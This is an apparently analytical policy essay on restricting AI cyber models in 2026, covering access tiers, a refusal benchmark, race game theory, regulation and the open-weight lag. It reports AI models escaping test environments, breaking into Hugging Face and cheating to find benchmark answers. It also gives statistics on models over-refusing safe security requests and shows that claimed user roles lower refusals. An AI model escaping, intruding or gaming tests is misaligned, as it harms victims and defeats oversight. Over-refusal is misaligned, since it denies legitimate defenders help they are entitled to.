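O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues for giving small defenders access. Vetted access helps companies with security budgets, but those companies depend on open-source projects that have none, and whose maintainers have to deal with what others find when they search the code with AI.

Developers have responded to this with donations to open-source security and access tiers that individuals can join. But even a free, unrestricted model would not solve the maintainers' main problem, which is a lack of time. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reported on Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files. In May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview, Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on security issues and called this unsustainable. The project appeared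 to have received about $11,000 in sponsorship, $10,000 of it from Google.

A free tool for finding flaws would bring a program's maintainer more reports. It could also draft patches, but a maintainer who knows the program would still have to check them. Patches already lag far behind the flaws that Anthropic alone has reported.

Some advocates of openness accept this. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, says that Mythos does not solve the problem of patching. It argues that governments should put their money and attention into faster repairs and sturdier systems instead of controlling access, and criticises a proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2027. This is a good argument for funding repairs but a weaker one against staging, because a developer can restrict a model and pay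 maintainers at the same time.

### The Hugging Face incident

Safeguards can also hinder large defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several clusters of machines over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to use AI to analyze it quickly.

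Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company. They finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

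The intruder turned out to be the group of OpenAI models whose break-in delayed Astra. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test.

Supporters of open models saw the episode as evidence for their position. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face was more restrained in its disclosure. It called the episode "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

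The incident is good evidence that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when help is most needed. But it does little to show that attackers have substitutes, because the attacker was a closed developer's model with its safeguards turned off, not an outsider using an open-weight model.

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, gave a narrower diagnosis, that no leading provider offered genuine incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. This was not quite right, because OpenAI already had a programme for verified defenders, though Hugging Face joined it only after the attack. Defenders need to be verified before an emergency for such a programme to help. Anthropic's later target of two days for an application would be too slow for a break-in that unfolds over a weekend.

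### CyberDualEval

A more systematic study followed in November. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested whether ten models could tell safe security requests from risky ones. They took 430 tasks from real software flaws and hacking exercises and split each into three phases:

- **Analysis:** The model reads the code, without being told what is wrong, and must find and explain a flaw.
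- **Proof of concept:** The model gets a description of the flaw and must show that it is real, for example by making the program crash.
- **Exploit:** The model gets the same description and must achieve something an attacker would want, such as running commands on the server.

The middle phase is the hardest to judge because a proof of concept can range from a harmless crash to a nearly finished attack. Three security experts therefore scored each one from 1 (it shows only that the flaw can be reached) to 4 (an attacker could use it almost unchanged). To check the scale, the researchers gave an open-weight DeepSeek model finished proofs of concept and asked it to write exploits. It succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks with those rated 4, compared with 15 when it started from nothing.

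Saebo and colleagues counted all analysis and the demonstrations rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end of that range, helped with nearly all the analysis but refused every proof of concept, however harmless. Claude Opus 5.5, at the high end, also refused about half the analysis. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk demonstrations but only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

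Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters rather than the models themselves. Providers could therefore prevent many of these refusals for approved users by relaxing the filters, without retraining a model.

Each of the three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. Of the requests whose results the researchers could check, the models completed 62–68% of the safe ones and 59–64% of the risky ones. Defenders who used these models got more help than they would have from most of the closed models, and attackers would also get more help.

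The researchers then tested whether an explanation from the user would help. They gave five of the models 50 of the tasks with a short introduction, in which the user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's own security team or a hired tester, or said that the task was part of a benchmark. Three models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it accepted only between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe ones, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the introduction.

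Defenders therefore gain little by explaining their situation, since an attacker can give the same explanation. This is a reason for providers to check identity outside the conversation, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. The study supports the complaint that ordinary safeguards burden defenders, but better vetting would address much of it without anyone publishing weights.

The researchers ran each model only once. They used known flaws and described them to the models in the two riskier phases, so the open-weight models' success is weak evidence that they can find new flaws or carry out long attacks, where Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead. Three of the researchers work for the security firm depthfirst, which signed Microsoft's letter.

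### Who gets to choose

Stimson argues that restricted access leaves a few companies and US agencies to decide who may use advanced AI and how it answers. This objection would stand even if developers chose their partners well. At first, Fable 5 did not notify users when it switched to a weaker model because a safeguard had flagged possible distillation. Researchers protested, and two days after the June release Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. The government's order followed the next day.

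Stimson notes that the order came soon after a public dispute over military use of Claude, which raised the suspicion that officials could use safety controls to punish a company. Other countries also have reason to worry, because the US government had shown it could cut them off. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* observed that businesses and governments were hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. In April, Lambert had objected to relying on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure, calling it "not a tenable equilibrium".

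OpenAI and Google now run similar programmes, so defenders no longer depend on a single company, though all three companies are American. Publishing weights would spread power further, but Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised chips, which anyone running a large model needs.

Stimson also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Its objection therefore applies mainly to lasting control. A delay of a few months gives a company much less power than the permanent tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI have since built.

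Three days after Microsoft's letter appeared, Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also disputed the idea that equal access favours defenders. It argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. That example is evidence against a general rule that wide access is safer, but it does not settle the question for software, where a defender can sometimes ship a fix in days.

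### Degrees of openness

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of open weights without publishing every model immediately. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers who plan to publish weights first offer the model in closed form or through structured access, and wait until enough time has passed without substantial harm. Staging would then be a step toward open release. The proposal does not specify how long developers should wait, and users who behave well while a developer is monitoring them may behave differently with their own copy of the model.

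Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. For those above a risk threshold, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives medical data to approved scientists. Others could work with the model in a sandbox without holding a copy. The sandbox is safer because an approved researcher could leak downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

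*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases the scrutiny a model receives on its marginal risk. A model that only matches what is cheap and available elsewhere adds little risk, while one that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to policies that would always keep open models behind the frontier, though it grants that the risks there may be unfamiliar.

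Lambert suggested measuring how fast open models are catching up in cybersecurity and, if necessary, regulating that ability rather than open models in general.

All these schemes depend on developers testing their models before release, but few do so thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's testing standards, and most met none.

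## The case for binding rules and the case for voluntary agreements

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all chose to restrict their strongest cyber models, and any of them could reverse that decision. Supporters of binding rules, meaning legal duties that a public authority can enforce, expect competition to weaken this restraint. Supporters of voluntary agreements think companies have their own reasons to be careful, and that laws would slow companies down and might not work. Two small examples from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, show what each side has to assume.

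### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that companies A and B are each about to finish a model that can attack software. Each can hold back until it has good safeguards and defenders have had time to prepare, or it can race to release first. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn $6 billion each. If only one races, it earns $10 billion and the other $3 billion. Racing also risks a disastrous attack that would hurt the whole industry. This risk lowers each company's expected earnings by $2 billion, whether one or both race. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

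| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 4 each, though they would get 6 each if both held back.

Promises fail here even between companies that trust each other. Even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A gains 2 by breaking its own. If any company that raced were fined 4, racing would bring A 4 if B held back and nothing if B raced, while holding back would still bring 6 or 1. Both companies would therefore hold back, and both would be richer than if both raced, so a company can sincerely ask for a law that binds itself.

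### The assurance game

Now raise each company's expected loss from a disaster from 2 to 5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| A races | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by holding back. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone.

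A needs to be confident that B will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to do the same. At 50%, holding back is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 3. At 90%, holding back is worth 5.2 and racing 4.6. An inspector who could raise A's confidence from 50% to 90% would change A's decision without any fine. If the expected loss were 7, A would need to be only a little more than 50% sure of B.

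### Which game the industry is playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* appeared after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. The signatories said that no developer could risk slowing down alone. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, so it does not show which one applies. A company that knew its rivals were holding back would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but would hold back too in a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, for the view that the race between states is a trust dilemma. They argue that racing makes great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint.

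Companies may also prefer racing together to holding back together. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two cautious companies earn 1 point each per round and two reckless ones earn 2 each. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it gives the players no reason to want an agreement. However, the game adds a risk that a reckless company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that mutual caution earns more once an always-reckless company's risk of this loss exceeds about 13%.

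Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, somewhere between the two. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow with the distance. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two thresholds:

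- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety research, so no lasting restraint is stable. This is the deadlock case.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

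When safety research moves at half the maximum speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows until a determined rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. That small loss is enough to keep both racing. Faster safety research favours restraint because racing then brings less extra growth.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide a new model until they release it. A company that cheats can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival's response cannot erase that lead. Across much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if cheating is discovered quickly. In effect, secrecy can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal work. Lorica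 (2026) reports in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that Anthropic already gives METR's researchers access much like an employee's.

Whether voluntary agreements are enough may also depend on the kind of restraint. A company that slows its training risks losing its lead, while one that restricts a cyber model can still sell it to approved customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restraint over releases in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they would keep a promise to slow development.

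### Many developers

Trust is harder to sustain in a larger group. Suppose that A faces the second table, that one racing rival is enough to make restraint fail, and that A is 95% sure that each rival will hold back, independently of the others. With five rivals, the chance that all hold back is about 77%, just above the 75% that A needs. With six, it is about 74%, and A should race.

In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), deterring teams from cutting corners also requires a higher chance of detection when more teams compete. Teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team caught cutting corners earns nothing that round. If cutting corners doubles a team's speed and being safe costs nothing, the model's formula implies that with two teams, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter one from cutting corners while the other is safe. With five teams, the chance must be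 40%, because a team that cuts corners has more competitors to take customers from.

Voluntary restraint can fail even when every developer wants the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who share that aim and can each take some far-reaching step alone. If everyone acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. For example, suppose releasing a model would do more harm than good, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one will release it is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The developer who most underestimates the harm in effect makes the decision for everyone, which Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares to an auction where the winner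 is likely to be someone who overestimated the prize.

GPT-2 is a small example of the limits of voluntary restraint. Leahy withheld his copy of the model, but Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, so the public had the weights anyway.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone defer to the group instead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have often done good, and that even the principle's proponents concede history does not clearly support it. This is a good reason not to require consensus for everything, but it is less persuasive for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can reverse that mistake. An agreement among the most careful developers does not solve the problem, because the developer most likely to misjudge the danger may never sign.

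### Harm to outsiders

Both tables count only the companies' own losses. Suppose the disaster in the first table also costs hospitals, customers and everyone else an expected 16. Two racing companies would then earn 8 between them while costing others twice as much. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out losses to outsiders, but note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took those losses into account.

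Liability is one way to make them do so. If courts charged the racers for the full 16, a lone racer would end up with −8 instead of 8, and two racers would have −4 each. Each developer would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants strong liability and regulation because, he argues, the costs of unsafe decisions fall on the American people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

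In practice, it is hard to work out who should pay. Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that built a product on it, and doubts that insurers could price such risks with so little history. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Still, the risk to outsiders is a reason not to rely on voluntary agreements alone. Even companies that keep an agreement faithfully will tend to choose the amount of caution that suits them, which may be less than the public would want.

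### Arguments for binding rules

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, said that AI's growing role in developing AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane objects that leading developers largely set their own rules for risks that affect everyone, and wants common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting instead. Lehane also makes the commercial argument that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust. OpenAI would also develop standards with other companies now, as a supplement to the law.

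One would expect this from a careful company in a prisoner's dilemma. Stanciuc (2026) is more suspicious, remarking in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Rules that a rich company can easily afford may keep out poorer rivals. Lehane tries to address this concern by limiting the duties to a handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable models.

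That limit could leave a large gap. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier, but does not want safety law to become "open-weights policy by another name". If Congress defines the frontier as whatever the leading developers have at the time, a developer some months behind could publish weights as dangerous as Mythos Preview and have no duties. A fixed capability threshold would cover that developer. Lehane asks for "capability-based" rules, which could mean either definition.

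A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate (ARI, 2026). Their case rests on distrust of the companies, which they say have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and they want the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits. They also want more scrutiny before companies use models internally, which is where the hidden progress described by Fudenberg and Koh would take place.

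The signatories want Congress to set a minimum that state laws can exceed. OpenAI's policy blueprint, as Zvi describes it in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would instead have Congress override state laws on frontier safety in exchange for national requirements.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, begins with the problem of the least cautious developer, since restraint "only holds if no one else builds the same thing". The European Union already has binding rules that cover the riskiest open-weight models and apply to foreign developers. CEPS considers these rules mostly adequate as written but weakly enforced. Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights.

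CEPS therefore wants duties for the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and a European office that can test models' cyber abilities itself. By its own account, model files also spread through mirrors and torrents, so the platform duties might deter casual users more than determined ones. Its most hopeful scenario still begins with voluntary restraint, as other developers copy Project Glasswing and European pressure turns the practice into a lasting norm.

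### Arguments for voluntary agreements

The Trump administration's main argument against binding rules is competition with China. In May Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI security, saying that nothing should "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. The version signed in June creates no "mandatory governmental licensing" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House science office said that overseeing every new model would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026)). In September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves.

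In the argument about China, the two countries are players in the first table, where America does better by racing whatever China does. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one to a duty to report a break-in or have an outsider test a model, because a developer can do either without losing its lead.

Google called the June order an "important step forward" for defenders, and Anthropic said it would strengthen American leadership, according to AFP (2026). Both companies praised the order's aims more than its voluntary form. Companies can also support binding rules and voluntary agreements at the same time. OpenAI's president signed the September accord less than three weeks after the company asked Congress for a law, and the accord says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

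Speed and flexibility are better reasons to prefer voluntary agreements, at least for now. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among legislators in mid-September. Companies can act at once, and they can revise their policies quickly, as Project Zero and Anthropic did when they shortened their disclosure deadlines in November. If a statute had fixed the old 90-day deadline, legislators would have had to amend it first. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that developers need room to innovate in safety and security as well as in capabilities.

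Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, thinks governments lack clear definitions and staff. Some proposals would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces later AI. Lorica asks whether that would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training system. Agencies will also struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology. Private auditors could help, but they might have the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments while banks paid them to rate their securities.

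Voluntary audits have the same weakness. Under the September accord, each company works with an outside auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's own board. This may help directors, but it does little to give companies the confidence in one another that an assurance game requires unless rivals can also see the results.

Most of these critics accept some rules. Lorica supports monitoring of AI agents, reports of serious incidents and security requirements for training, all of which are easier to define than self-improvement. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry, as long as it replaces a "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork of state laws.

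### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

- **How far do open-weight models lag behind closed ones?** If the answer is years, an agreement among a few American companies could be worth a great deal. CEPS puts it at about six months, which leaves little time for either a promise or a new law to work.
- **Do defenders use their head start?** If most flaws stay unpatched, requiring staged release by law will not help much, and the money would be better spent on repairs.
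- **Do companies keep promises that have become expensive?** If they do, trust and inspection may be enough. Promises that cost nothing to keep tell us little.
- **Can the law reach open-weight and foreign developers?** If not, binding rules will mainly restrain companies that were already being careful, and the least cautious developer will still decide when everyone gets the ability.

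## How soon open-weight models follow, and what their makers hold back

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. In most 2026 measurements of cyber ability, it was four to seven months. One open-weight model has already nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, though not at everything else.

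### The British study

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

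The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person with little knowledge of security. Another 25 required one to three years' experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

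The second test was the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The simulated company has about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best cyber models even then.

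UK AISI put the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of those released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. UK AISI probably underrates the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

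The most important caveat is that the closed models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all older than the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If the lag had stayed the same, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. It would have taken longer if the jump depended on something open-weight developers lacked, such as computing power.

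The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although the extra attempts help little if it always gets stuck at the same point.

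### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average and completed it in one of ten runs. Opus 4.6 had got about as far, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and completed three runs. The strongest American models were by then averaging 28.5 steps.

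K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for reaching the faulty code or making it crash, and the final stage is running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview in CAISI's earlier test. K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

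Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. In September Anthropic's researchers compared it with their own model, Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without help. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance.

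Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at building exploits. Less than five months after the restriction began, an open-weight model from Z.ai had nearly matched it at that skill. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to need another 6 to 12 months to reach that level, but Z.ai took less than three months.

On a broader measure, GLM-5.3 seems to be further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks it first among open-weight models on an index of cyber ability, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview. Results for whole attacks are also mixed. The security firm Irregular recorded some successes by GLM-5.3 in multistage attacks but caught the model breaking its instructions in separate tests,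 as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Cheating can make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is, though escaping a test environment is itself a useful hacking skill.

GLM-5.3 is good enough to be dangerous to people who update their software late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 turned them into exploits that need only one click from the victim, for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a month is a short time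 and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn and solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test. This figure is hard to compare with Mythos Preview's scores because Moonshot's test is evidently easier than ExploitBench. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, each of which required it to run its own code on the target, something it had never managed on ExploitBench.

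The most recent comparison, from 3 December, covers general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each open-weight model's weights and the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of many tests. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

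| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag at release | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview (nearly) | Just under 5 months | Blanco |
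| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |

### What the lag does not measure

After an open-weight model is released, its lag grows until a better one replaces it. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after its release because no better open-weight model appeared. If a better one arrived every three months, and each was four months behind at release, people who relied on open weights would be four to seven months behind, or five and a half on average.

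Some people also have access to a model before its release date. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, which lengthened their lead. But Raschka notes that developers may reach a score in private well before they publish, and this is true of followers too. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before anyone could download it. A government able to demand a copy, or a thief, could have obtained it during that time.

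The gap in ability that a given lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated from tests up to 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months. With a doubling time of eight months, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 71% as long, and a model seven months behind about 55%. If the doubling time fell to four months, those figures would drop to about 50% and 30%. The gap in ability can therefore grow even while the lag shrinks. An eight-month lag at the slower pace leaves the follower at 50% of the leader's task length, while a five-month lag at the faster pace leaves it at about 42%.

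The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 general benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. UK AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, so its estimate is less likely to understate the lag.

An attacker without approved access may find an open-weight model more useful than a stronger closed one. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before comparing them with K3, so those models' scores reflect what their developers and some approved users can get. Ordinary customers get much less help with hacking, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

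Finally, people who download a model still have to run it or pay a company to host it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, about a ninth as many. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot's service, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. These prices are unlikely to deter a criminal group that expects to earn more than $1,000 from an exploit.

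### Distillation

Some of the lag may depend on when the leaders release their models. In distillation, a follower sends a leading model a large number of tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes fewer resources than discovering how to produce the answers, but the follower can copy only the answers it can get from the leader's model. A follower that relied entirely on distillation could not start until the leader gave it some form of access. If the leader delayed its release by three months, that follower would be delayed by three months as well, while a follower that had developed the same skill independently would lose no time.

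Distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at general work. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and few exploits. If this is right, restricting access both keeps attackers away from the model and deprives followers of the examples they would need to copy its most dangerous skill.

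But distillation is unlikely to explain everything. Because of the government order in June, the public had Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot launched K3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", but Opus 4.8 was only about two weeks old at the time. A company can collect many answers in two weeks and use them in the last stages of training, but it could hardly build a whole model from them.

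Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own changes to the model's design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even though American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation between the two releases. A lull of about two months in major Chinese releases followed the stronger defences, and critics took it as a sign that Chinese developers could not progress without copying. But GLM-5.3 came out during that lull.

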